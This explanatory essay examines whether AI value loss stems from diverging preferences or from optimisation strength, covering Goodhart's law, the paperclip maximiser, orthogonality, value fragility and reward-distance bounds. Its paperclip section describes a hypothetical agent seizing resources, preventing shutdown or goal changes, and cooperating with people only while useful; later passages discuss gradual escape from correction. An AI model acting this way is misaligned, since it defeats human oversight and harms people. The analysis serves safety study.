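# Preference divergence and optimisation strength as causes of value loss from AI agents

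## What the agent wants and how hard it pursues it

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions for their results. A chess program does this on a board, and a software agent with access to email, a bank account and a code editor does it in the wider world. Such an agent can leave people worse off because its preferences differ from theirs, or because it pursues those preferences so hard that even a slight difference does serious harm. Writers on AI safety disagree about which of these causes is more to blame. Those who blame the preferences try to give agents better ones, while those who blame how hard agents pursue them look for agents that deliberately stop short of the option they rank highest, an approach called mild optimisation.

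In both explanations, a world state is a complete way the world could turn out, and a utility function gives each world state a number, higher for the states that an agent or a person prefers. People can rarely write down their own utility function, so they give an agent a proxy, which is something simpler to pursue instead. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) lists some familiar proxies: test scores for education, GDP for welfare, citation counts for good research, and step counts for health.

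Suppose someone wants a healthy year and lets a software assistant run their calendar, but the assistant's utility function is their average daily step count, in tens of thousands. We can group the possible years into four kinds and give them invented but not absurd numbers. The base probability is how likely each kind of year would be if nobody tried to influence the outcome.

| Kind of year | Base probability | Assistant's utility | Owner's utility |
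|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sitting, 3,000 steps a day | 0.500 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Some walking, 7,000 steps | 0.350 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Long daily walks, 12,000 steps | 0.149 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Walking all day on stress fractures, 40,000 steps | 0.001 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The assistant and its owner rank the first three years in the same order. They disagree only about the fourth, which almost never happens by itself.

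### How hard the agent optimises

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the older measure of optimisation strength. It starts with the share of all possible outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. The agent's optimisation strength, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one over that share. An agent that achieves one of the best 1 in 1,024 outcomes by its own ranking has exerted 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. Each further bit halves that share. For cases where outcomes are not all equally likely to begin with, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default probability distribution, so 2 bits means that an outcome at least as good would have happened by default one time in four. On that version, the assistant exerts 2.7 bits if it brings about the year of long walks, and just under 10 if it brings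 about the year of stress fractures.

The other measure is the optimising power, k, of what *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) calls a Boltzmann optimizer. This optimizer multiplies the base probability of each state, p(x), by e^(k × g(x)), where g(x) is the agent's utility for that state, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At k = 0 the probabilities don't change. As k grows, probability shifts from the states the agent ranks low to the ones it ranks high, until nearly all of it is on the highest-ranked states.

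The exponential form solves a natural problem. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility minus a penalty for departing from the base distribution. A standard way to measure the departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a proof that when the penalty is 1/k times this divergence, the Boltzmann distribution is the only maximiser. A large k therefore describes an agent with only a small penalty for departing from the base distribution. Physicists know the form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it for themselves.

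Neither measure of optimisation strength is absolute. The strength that a given k represents depends on the units of utility, so recording the steps in thousands makes the same k ten times as strong. The number of bits depends on the base distribution. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that choosing this distribution is most of the problem, since getting a taco takes little optimisation in Berkeley and a great deal in a desert. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) warns against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation, because one method can produce a lot of divergence through changes that do not improve the reward, while another can change behaviour substantially with very little divergence.

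A more basic limitation is that both measures refer only to the agent's own ranking. Yudkowsky raises the case of a coin that someone flips 30 times, with a random-looking result. How could anyone know that a mind didn't want precisely that string? If one did, hitting it took 30 bits, and to everybody else it looks like noise. Ten bits spent on curing a disease are likewise the same quantity as ten bits spent on spreading it. Nothing follows about human value until somebody sets the agent's ranking beside the human one. (The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, draws a similar line between ability and aim.)

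Optimisation narrows the range of likely outcomes. In the example, two kinds of year share 85% of the probability with no steering, and at k = 3 a single kind has 94%. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) bases its definition on this narrowing. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations into a much smaller set of target configurations, and that keeps doing so when disturbed. Builders working on a house and their materials form such a system, because if someone pulls down a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day. Billiard balls don't, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water doesn't either, because although it keeps the water in, nothing draws back a molecule that gets out.

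Narrowing the range of outcomes need not harm anyone. Finished houses are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of bricks and timber, and the people who order one are pleased to get it. But Flint also describes how a small change can redirect the whole process. Flipping the sign on the right computation in a robot that moves balls to the bottom of a valley will make it try to move them to the highest point instead.

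### What people lose

Value loss is a drop in human utility, which Neth measures from two baselines. Ideal proxy loss is the human utility of the best achievable state minus the human utility of the state that maximises the proxy. Actual proxy loss replaces the best achievable state with the status quo. Ideal loss is always at least as large as actual loss, because the status quo is itself achievable. Ideal loss is also the most human utility worth giving up to discover and maximise the true utility function.

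Neth defines both for an agent that fully maximises the proxy. The same subtraction works on expected utility at any optimisation strength, with the year without steering as the status quo.

| k | KL divergence from base (bits) | Chance of the fracture year | Owner's expected utility | Loss against the best year | Loss against the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0 |
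| 1 | 0.2 | 3% | 0.56 | 0.34 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 43% | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 94% | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

At k = 1 the owner falls well short of the best available year but is still better off than with no assistant. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to much theoretical work on misaligned AI because results that compare performance only with the optimum cannot distinguish a disappointing agent, like this one, from a harmful one. Their threshold is baseline value, the value people get if they deploy no agent, which includes the improvements they go on making without one. Not every fall below the baseline is a catastrophe, and they give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. To grade the damage, they also use orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want.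 The closer an agent brings the world to orthogonal value, the more of the benefit of past human effort it has undone.

### Goodhart's law

In the table, the owner's utility rises and then collapses, while the assistant's own expected utility keeps rising. Pursuing a proxy past the point where the owner's utility starts to fall is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to Keith Hoskin and credit Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

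Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, which Garrabrant (2017) distinguishes in *Goodhart Taxonomy* using examples from basketball. Height helps a player, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who is only six foot three. Anyone who selects for height also selects for whatever else makes people tall. This mechanism, regressional Goodhart, is fairly benign because picking the tallest candidate is still the best strategy when height is the only information available. The result is worse than the best achievable choice, but seldom worse than a random one.

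Extremal Goodhart is worse. Two measures that agree in ordinary cases can diverge at the extremes, because extreme cases differ in kind from those in which the agreement was observed. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes two ways this can happen. A rule may be a simplification that fits ordinary cases well but was always too crude for the rest, or the relationship itself may change beyond some boundary, as the one between wind speed and height does above the atmospheric boundary layer. Steps and health can diverge in this way too, since they rise together in only 99.9% of unsteered years and the assistant has a strong incentive to find the remaining 0.1%.

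### Strength or target

The short forum post *Optimization & AI Risk* (2025) argues that intelligence is optimisation and that too much optimisation is bad, for two reasons. First, a world that somebody else has strongly optimised is unlikely to be one you would have chosen. Second, even your own stated goals go wrong if something pursues them hard enough. For example, a superintelligent genie told to keep you safe would probably lock you in a white room with soft walls. A footnote considers whether the problem with the genie is a badly specified goal rather than optimisation itself, and concludes that it seems to be a bit of both.

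*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) makes a fuller case that optimisation strength is the source of danger. In its example, a user asks a text-prediction model, which has no wants and no memory between queries, for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model replies with a short program that queries it for ideas, asks it for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever comes back. The model was not trying to become an agent. The program was a very good answer that was easy to find, and the essay sees danger in this because "being really, really good at general tasks makes dangerous things accessible". It gives physics and genetics as examples from human history. People did not take up either in order to end the human race, but their work still made nuclear weapons and engineered viruses accessible.

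Those who blame the target can accept that whole story and still fault the request, because the user asked for paperclips by tomorrow and left out everything else that matters to people. Had the program pursued what its user cared about, its power would have been welcome. The mathematics partly supports this view. Under the definition that Cross and colleagues use, the expected value of an optimiser's target approaches its maximum as the optimiser's power grows, so if the target is the human utility function itself, people end up with the best world available to them. The obvious reply is that nobody can supply that function. Neth calls this a dilemma, because a utility function broad enough to be true is too complicated to write down, and any function simple enough to write down is open to Goodhart's law. If every powerful agent will have a proxy for its target, limiting its power looks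 like the more practical remedy.

Each side identifies a necessary condition for value loss. An assistant with an odd preference for stress fractures does its owner no harm while it is switched off, and if it had the owner's own utility function, stronger optimisation would only help. Deciding which factor matters more requires comparing an amount of strength with an amount of divergence, but divergence has not yet been defined as a quantity. Some definitions make it all or nothing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that, if misalignment means having an undesirable goal, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. By that standard practically every agent is misaligned, so the definition doesn't help identify the dangerous ones.

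How far apart the assistant and its owner are depends on the measure. Weighted by how often each kind of year occurs without steering, they disagree about one year in a thousand. If we compare the years two at a time, the assistant puts three of the six pairs in the wrong order. If we look only at the year it likes best, the disagreement is as large as it could be, because the owner likes that year least. The same numbers in the table therefore fit two explanations: the assistant had a nearly perfect target and turning up the dial caused the loss, as the first measure suggests, or its target was terrible all along and the weak settings hid this, as the last one suggests.

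People can usually observe average error over ordinary cases, but it can be a badly misleading measure of divergence. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as the true goal plus a discrepancy and ask what happens to the goal as selection on the proxy grows without limit. When goal and discrepancy both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more, the expected goal keeps rising. If the two are also independent and the goal has twice the variance, the expected goal rises by about two thirds of a unit for each further unit of proxy. But the expected goal falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises in a case they examine where the discrepancy has a heavy tail, so that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so, and large errors tend to occur when the goal is low. Average error alone therefore cannot predict whether a stronger agent will help or harm people, and a measure meant to predict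 this has to include the rare large errors and where they occur.

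## The paperclip maximiser: preferences far from human ones

In the step-count example, the size of the disagreement between the assistant and its owner depended on how one measured it. In the best-known thought experiment about AI risk, the agent's preferences are far from human ones on any sensible measure. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in its future light cone, meaning everywhere its actions could ever affect. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. This agent ranks two worlds with the same number of paperclips equally, even if only one of them has people in it.

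A paperclip maximiser could harm people without any ill will towards them. More matter and energy would let it make more paperclips, so it has a reason to acquire both. Bostrom expects this to become much easier as technology matures, since a single self-replicating space probe could go on to colonise a large part of the observable universe using few resources beyond those needed to build and launch it. The agent also has a reason to keep itself running and to stop anyone changing its goal, because a successor with other aims would make fewer paperclips. People might get in the way, and their bodies contain matter it could use. The agent might treat them very well while cooperation was the best available way to make paperclips, but it would stop as soon as it expected to make more without them.

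People lose nearly everything relative to both the status quo and the best achievable world. The outcome is close to what Marklund and colleagues call orthogonal value.

### Could such an agent exist?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary more or less independently. It is his answer to many people's first reaction, that anything clever enough to colonise galaxies would realise that paperclips are pointless. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Searching for the plan that makes the most paperclips is the same kind of task as searching for the plan that cures the most patients, and an agent can get better at searching without changing what it searches for.

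The thesis is compatible with objective morality. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but an excellent planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

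Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), concedes that the orthogonality thesis "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is will never get anything done. He sets such cases aside and defends the rest of the thesis by considering what denying it would imply. If no efficient agent could pursue some goal G, then a human society that badly wanted to build one would fail, even with a million years and vast resources. It would also be impossible to build an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, because connecting one to a human-level agent with goal G would produce a superintelligent agent that pursues G. The oracle argument is hard to reject, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the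 consequences of its own actions, and it would be odd if that skill worked only for approved goals.

These arguments support the claim that such an agent is possible, which Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Orthogonality Thesis* calls the weak form of the thesis. The strong form is that an agent that pursues a goal need be no more complicated or inefficient than the goal itself requires. To make the strong form plausible, the article supposes that aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would remember to eat and to do useful science along the way. An agent that pursued paperclips for their own sake would have to answer the same questions about how many paperclips each plan would yield.

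The strong form of the orthogonality thesis is much less secure. In the discussion below the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the best evidence for orthogonality concerns imaginary agents with unlimited computing power, so it is weak evidence about efficiency. A real system might have to work constantly to stop internal processes from spreading at the expense of its goal, and a system with simple values might need to do less of that work. If orthogonality failed in this way, Christiano thought, agents with human values would be more likely to be handicapped than paperclip maximisers. He guessed that the handicap would be regrettable but far from catastrophic.

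How likely anyone is to build such an agent is a separate question. Bostrom says that a superintelligence devoted to the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one with a complex purpose such as human welfare, but that is an engineering claim and needs its own evidence. The forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who write about AI risk of defending only the possibility of a clever agent with terrible goals, then arguing as though they had shown that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated in practice. According to the post, this exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Armstrong argues that particular teams will build the first advanced AIs by particular methods, aiming at a narrow range of goals. He concludes that, for designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

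The weak form of the thesis is enough to show that making an agent more intelligent does not by itself bring its preferences closer to human ones, though it usually lets the agent optimise harder. A divergence that does no damage in a weak agent may therefore still be there when the agent is strong. But the thesis does not imply anything about how large the divergence will be. It is compatible with every AI maximising paperclips, and equally with every AI valuing green tea slightly too much.

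### Does intelligence favour some goals?

Some critics think that intelligence and goals are more closely tied than this. The post *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, where engineers can build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a single AI can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Its argument concerns only the second. Switching is easy for a system with a separate world model, planner and reward function. Many systems that learn by trial and error instead learn directly which actions work well under one reward function. This takes far less computation than planning afresh each time, but it can leave them unable to act effectively under a different one.

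If that is right, nobody is likely to give a finished superintelligence the goal of making paperclips. The argument is less reassuring about a system that acquires a bad goal during training, because its competence and its goal would develop together. A crude early goal might change as the system became more capable, but the argument doesn't show that it would change for the better.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) poses a bolder challenge. The post accepts that very strange minds are possible, but argues that among agents that arise, improve themselves and compete, selection favours those whose goals naturally involve becoming more intelligent, keeping options open and understanding the world. Paperclip maximisers would therefore lose out to them.

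Critics of the post replied that nobody had denied this, because orthogonality is a claim about which designs are possible, and competition can still make some goals more common than others. They also pointed out that an agent that had defeated its rivals would no longer face much selection. The post's defender answered that even a sole ruler has to cope with expansion, errors and rivals within its own ranks, and will stagnate if it stops getting smarter. Arbital seems to have the better reply to the selection argument. A paperclip maximiser can see that science will help it make paperclips without valuing knowledge for its own sake, so it need not fall behind agents that do value it that way.

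The post also argues that an agent reflective enough to conquer the world would probably notice that its goal was an accident of training. But noticing this is no reason to disown the goal. People know that evolution gave them their values by accident, and most of them still care about their children. If the post is right about selection, people are not much safer, since the goal it predicts will win is "neither human morality nor paperclips, but intelligence optimization itself".

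Academic philosophers also disagree over the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon suggested that the standard argument for AI risk uses it in two senses. In their view, orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving given goals, but a machine that could overpower humanity would need general intelligence, which might include the ability to question its goals. Haggstrom (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the argument survives. Arbital notes that a machine able to rebuild the solar system to suit its purposes is just as dangerous whether or not we call it intelligent.

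### Leaving out one value

The paperclip maximiser has no human values. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that an agent could have nearly all of them and still produce a future worth almost nothing.

A mind with all of human morality except boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing again and again, would work out the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that cared about the feelings people enjoy, but not about what those feelings refer to, would feel as though it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. One that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this is possible. He claims there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value.

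One response is that a clever agent would promote the missing value anyway because it is useful. Curiosity and variety, for example, help almost any agent learn. In the discussion of another post, *On the fragility of values*, a critic observes that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it, so a thing can be plentiful without being anybody's goal. Yudkowsky answers that, in the case of boredom, an agent which explores only as a means will explore as much as is efficient and then repeat the best option it has found. People want novelty even after they have stopped learning from it. His answer seems right about boredom, but it is harder to say whether friendship or consciousness would arise as by-products of another goal, and the carbon dioxide example shows that one can't assume they wouldn't.

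*On the fragility of values* offers a compromise in which values are fairly robust once somebody has spelled them out in full as a utility function, but fragile while they are still being defined. Simple arithmetic supports the claim about robustness. If an agent's utility function is never wrong by more than e about any world state, then at worst the agent overrates its favourite state by e and underrates the truly best one by e. People therefore lose at most 2e relative to the best achievable state, however hard the agent optimises. Leaving boredom out of a description of human values is a small change to the description, but it makes the resulting utility function hugely wrong about a universe of endless repetition. "Slightly different values" can therefore mean a small error in the utility function or a small change to the description, and Yudkowsky's examples are small changes to the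 description that cause enormous errors in the utility function.

### How much of the loss comes from divergence?

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument that slight differences in preferences lead to value loss. The closest he finds is extremal Goodhart. Extreme optimisation searches far beyond the familiar states on which two utility functions agree. There, a state's top score on the slightly wrong function is no evidence of its score on the right one, so its expected value to people is about that of a random arrangement of matter, which is very little. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because it needs a much fuller account of when and why the two functions stop agreeing.

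He defines value fragility as the claim that if two value systems differ at least slightly, a future intensely optimised for one will be quite low in value according to the other. This applies in both directions, so a future run on human values might look nearly worthless to a misaligned AI, which gives the AI more reason to prevent it.

The paperclip maximiser is a poor test of the definition, because its preferences differ from human values far more than slightly. Even a fairly relaxed pursuit of human values involves few paperclips, and a relaxed pursuit of paperclips creates little that people value directly. On this view, a future devoted to paperclips would be bad mostly because the agent has the wrong goal, and extreme optimisation isn't needed to explain why.

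That verdict depends on the baseline. The loss is large compared with the best achievable world, however weak the agent is, because it never steers towards anything people want. But a weak paperclip maximiser does hardly any harm compared with the status quo. If it ran one small factory and bought its wire at the market price, its neighbours might never notice anything odd. It becomes a disaster only when it is strong enough to take what other people need. The extreme divergence does remove the benefits of mild steering. The step-counting assistant left its owner better off at k = 1 than with no assistant, but there is no similar setting at which making more paperclips keeps benefiting people once they have enough.

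The thought experiment also makes several assumptions about the agent that are easy to overlook. The agent has one goal, where people have many. Its utility is linear in resources, so ten times as much matter is ten times as good. It cares equally about every moment of an unlimited future, and it cares only about outcomes and follows no rules about how to achieve them. An agent without these features could have equally odd preferences but much less reason to act on them aggressively. For instance, if it could get 99% of its possible utility from a small amount of resources, it would gain little by seizing the galaxies. Bostrom thinks, however, that even a goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could lead an agent to acquire resources without limit, to keep checking its count. The thought experiment combines extreme divergence with an extreme incentive to optimise hard, which makes it vivid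 but not much use for telling the two apart.

Similar values are a better test of whether extreme optimisation is needed for value loss. Carlsmith's examples include an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly flawed concepts of all three. Another example is a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of wellbeing, and an average utilitarian, who wants the highest average. Both would cure malaria, but given a galaxy to fill, the first might create as many tolerable lives as possible and the second a few superb ones. When values are this close, limited pursuit of them tends to produce similar behaviour, and only a more extreme search makes the behaviour diverge. Carlsmith therefore thinks the argument requires some extremity, but leaves open how much is needed for which differences.

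### Is value really that fragile?

Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, with noticing that Yudkowsky's examples of "slightly different" preferences each delete an entire value. Grace expects a machine-learning system to make a different kind of error. Someone describing a face from scratch may forget to mention nostrils. A system that has learned from many faces will have an imperfect idea of a face, but most of the things it identifies as faces will still look very much like faces. Likewise, an AI that has learned human values from examples might aim at a future that people would recognise as wonderful, even if they could have imagined a better one.

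The natural reply is that an optimiser picks the highest-scoring example rather than a typical one. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get noise and strange repeated patterns that people can't recognise as anything. Grace's supporters can answer that richer training data would bring the network's concepts closer to human ones, and that an AI could keep learning while it acts. But the dispute is over the state the agent ranks highest, and her comparison with faces is about how good the learned concept usually is.

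Grace also questions the assumption that an AI would take over suddenly and fix its values for ever. The world is full of agents whose aims don't quite match everyone else's, such as companies and political movements, and laws and social pressure keep correcting them. If AI gains influence gradually, Grace sees no obvious reason to expect its errors to push the world off course faster than people can correct them. Sceptics reply that correction works now partly because no company or government is much more powerful than all the others combined. An AI could escape that restraint slowly, through a series of steps that each looked worthwhile.

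In this sense, fragility is how much worse things get for people when an agent's aims change slightly, which depends on what the agent then does. The same flawed utility function could be disastrous in an agent that maximises it and tolerable in one that optimises mildly or asks permission before doing anything irreversible. People who agree exactly about how far apart two value systems are can therefore disagree about whether value is fragile, because one pictures a sudden takeover by a maximiser and the other pictures many limited systems under supervision. The question would be easier to study if we specified a distance between utility functions and a set of reachable world states, then asked when the best state under one function is nearly best under the other, as in formal models of fragility.

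### Are people paperclip maximisers to each other?

The extremal Goodhart argument applies to humans as well as machines, and Carlsmith asks how many people's values would also produce a worthless future if optimised strongly enough. Some of his friends would be content with repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that have no connection to reality, both of which Yudkowsky describes as worthless futures. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness on balance, share much with negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it. Even classical utilitarians could split into factions over slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure, and each faction might regard the others' universe as no better than one full of paperclips.

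Carried far enough, the reasoning would leave a person unable to trust anyone else with the future. They couldn't even trust themselves a week later, since reading a book or falling in love might have changed their values a little. Carlsmith thinks the argument tends to lead to this conclusion, but he doesn't accept it. He thinks a great many people with such power would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. One possible objection is that people would converge on similar values if they reflected for long enough, but he calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is that people would at some point satisfy their selfish desires and then act on their more generous ones, but he asks why an AI's desires couldn't reach a limit too.

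He suggests that the comparison could help with the original question. If extremal Goodhart does little damage between people, that would be a clue about how much damage to expect from AIs whose values are also fairly close to ours. But no one has ever had the power to rearrange a galaxy to suit their values. Our evidence about how well people get on with one another's values comes from ordinary life, and it is already a premise of the argument that similar values mostly agree there.

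## An agent that agrees with people about almost every outcome

An agent's utility function could be slightly wrong about every outcome, or exactly right about nearly every outcome and badly wrong about the rest. Either kind of agent would seem to share our values in everyday use. Mathematical models suggest that strong optimisation is safe when all the errors are slight, but can be disastrous when a few are large.

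### Agreement about every outcome

As we saw, people lose at most 2ε if an agent is never wrong by more than ε about any world state. The same limit holds for policies, which are complete rules for how to act, each with a utility averaged over the world states it might lead to. If U is human utility, V is the agent's, a is the policy that is best for people and b is the one the agent ranks highest, then

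U(b) ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε.

The first and last steps follow from the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the agent likes b at least as much as a. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, people lose at most 0.10.

The same argument applies when the comparison is with the status quo. If a is what would happen without the agent, then any outcome the agent ranks at least as high as a leaves people at most 2ε worse off. This holds for weak and strong agents alike, so how hard the agent optimises hardly matters under this kind of agreement. Of all the results, this one is the most favourable to the view that divergence decides how much people lose.

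Most agents act over many steps. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves a version of the bound for agents that add up utility over time, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If a perfect maximiser's utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, people lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.05 and γ at 0.99, that bound is 10, compared with 0.10 for a single step. The most anyone could gain in total is 1/(1 − γ), or 100, so people still lose at most a tenth of it.

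An example shows that no smaller bound is possible. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one worth 1 to people and the other 1 − 2ε. The agent values both at 1 − ε, so it is never wrong by more than ε but is indifferent between them. If it always picks the worse one, people lose 2ε at every step. Random errors do less damage in this example. If each of the agent's utilities is independently ε too high or ε too low, with a ceiling of 1, the tie occurs only a quarter of the time, and the average loss falls to ε/2 per step.

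Tětek and colleagues find a less obvious danger in agents that have the right utility function but optimise imperfectly. Suppose such an agent can rewrite itself and accepts any plan whose discounted total is within 1 of the best possible total of 100. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, everything after the first 460 steps contributes less than 1 to that total. The agent could therefore turn itself into something that achieves nothing from then on, and the plan would still be acceptable. A perfect maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function wouldn't do this, because it would lose utility by its own measure. This is a worst case, and nothing pushes the imperfect agent towards that plan, but it means that weaker optimisation is not automatically safer.

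### Distances between reward functions

The largest error is an awkward measure of divergence because it depends on the scale of the agent's utility function. Doubling every number in the function leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged but may make the error enormous. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe the same problem for reward functions, which give an agent a number at each step. A common way to compare them is the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Two reward functions can be far apart on this measure yet rank all policies identically, or very close yet rank them in opposite orders. For example, a tiny multiple of the true reward is very close to the same multiple with its sign flipped, but the two rank policies in opposite orders.

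Testing a learned reward function on fresh data doesn't solve the problem either. A good score shows that the function is accurate in situations like those in the data, but an agent optimising the function will tend to end up in different ones.

STARC ("standardised reward comparison") is a family of distances between reward functions that avoid these faults. The calculation first removes differences that cannot affect how a reward function ranks policies. For example, a bonus for entering a room makes no difference if the agent loses the same amount, adjusted for discounting, on leaving. How an action's reward is divided among its possible results also makes no difference, as long as the average stays the same. The calculation then divides each function by its overall size, so that doubling all the numbers doesn't count as a change, and measures how far apart the two resulting functions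 are. The distance is zero exactly when the original functions rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance limits the harm an agent can do. If the agent likes policy q at least as much as policy p, then switching from p to q lowers human utility by at most C × d × R, where d is the distance, R is the gap in human utility between the best and worst policies, and C is a constant for the environment. They also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, so if the distance is large, the agent would approve of some switch that lowers human utility a lot. Any other distance with both bounds is within constant factors of STARC.

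In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for one STARC distance and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, two earlier measures. Estimating the distance in a larger environment is harder. In a simulation where an arm reaches for a target, random sampling gave a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a disguised version that ranks policies identically, although the correct distance was 0. It gave 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The estimates ranked the candidates correctly, but nobody could use them to certify that a particular reward function was safe.

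The bigger obstacle is that all these guarantees require someone to know human utility for every outcome an agent might reach. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the research by Cross and colleagues, says that a limit on the largest error would rule out the worst agents, but that people probably couldn't enforce one because the largest error is "a global property whose value can change drastically for localized changes". By checking a sample of outcomes, developers can at best show that an agent agrees with people about almost all outcomes.

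### One wrong state

Cross and colleagues examine how much protection that weaker assurance gives. In their model, developers train an agent, check that its utility function is close enough to the human one, and release it to optimise the world with increasing power. Their definition of an optimiser includes more than the Boltzmann optimiser. When utilities are bounded, a process qualifies if it leaves the base distribution unchanged at k = 0, never lowers the agent's expected utility as k rises, and makes the probability that the agent's utility exceeds any given level below its maximum approach 1 as k grows without limit. A process that moves straight to one of the agent's highest-utility states as soon as k is above zero therefore also qualifies.

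An agent's utility function is catastrophic if pursuing it ever harder drives expected human utility down to its lowest possible value, for every optimiser and base distribution. A function that does this under only some optimisers doesn't qualify. Cross and colleagues also define partial catastrophes, in which human utility ends up at or below some chosen level.

The simplest model has a finite number of states and utilities between 0 and 1. The developers' test limits the share of states to which the agent and people give different scores. If people give no state a score of exactly 1, then a catastrophic utility function can pass any test that allows even one disagreement. One such function matches the human utility function except that it gives a score of 1 to the state people like least. An agent with this function prefers that state to every other.

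In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People score letting both trains go straight on at 0.9, turning only the second train at 0.7, and turning only the first at 0.4. Turning both causes a crash, which they score at 0. The agent gives the same scores except for the crash, which it scores at 1.0.

Suppose the four settings are initially equally likely and the agent is a Boltzmann optimizer. The table compares its effect on expected human utility with the effects of two other agents. One scores the crash at 0.8, which is also badly wrong, and the other scores it correctly.

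| k | Crash scored 0 (correct) | Crash scored 0.8 | Crash scored 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Both flawed agents are wrong about one state in four by a huge amount, but one gives people the best possible outcome and the other gives them the worst. At full optimisation strength, the outcome depends on whether the error changes the top-ranked state. The agent that scores the crash at 0.8 still ranks it below both trains going straight on, which it scores at 0.9, while the agent that scores the crash at 1.0 ranks it first.

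With the 0.8 error and moderate optimisation strength (k = 10), the crash still has a 24% chance of happening, and people are 0.21 worse off than with the correct utility function. Stronger optimisation removes almost all of this loss, so a reader who saw only the middle column might conclude that making a flawed agent more powerful would fix it.

It can be hard to tell in advance which kind of error an agent has. If one agent scores the crash at 0.89 and another at 0.91, expected human utility at k = 10 is similar, at 0.49 for the first agent and 0.44 for the second. At k = 1,000, it is 0.90 for the first and 0.00 for the second.

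The agent that scores the crash at 0.8 is also safe only while its favourite option is available. If engineering work closes the straight route for one of the trains, the agent can't send both straight on, and the crash becomes its highest-ranked remaining setting, above the turn that people value at 0.7. The STARC guarantee covers every switch between policies that an agent would approve, so this agent's STARC distance from people would not be small even when all the routes are open.

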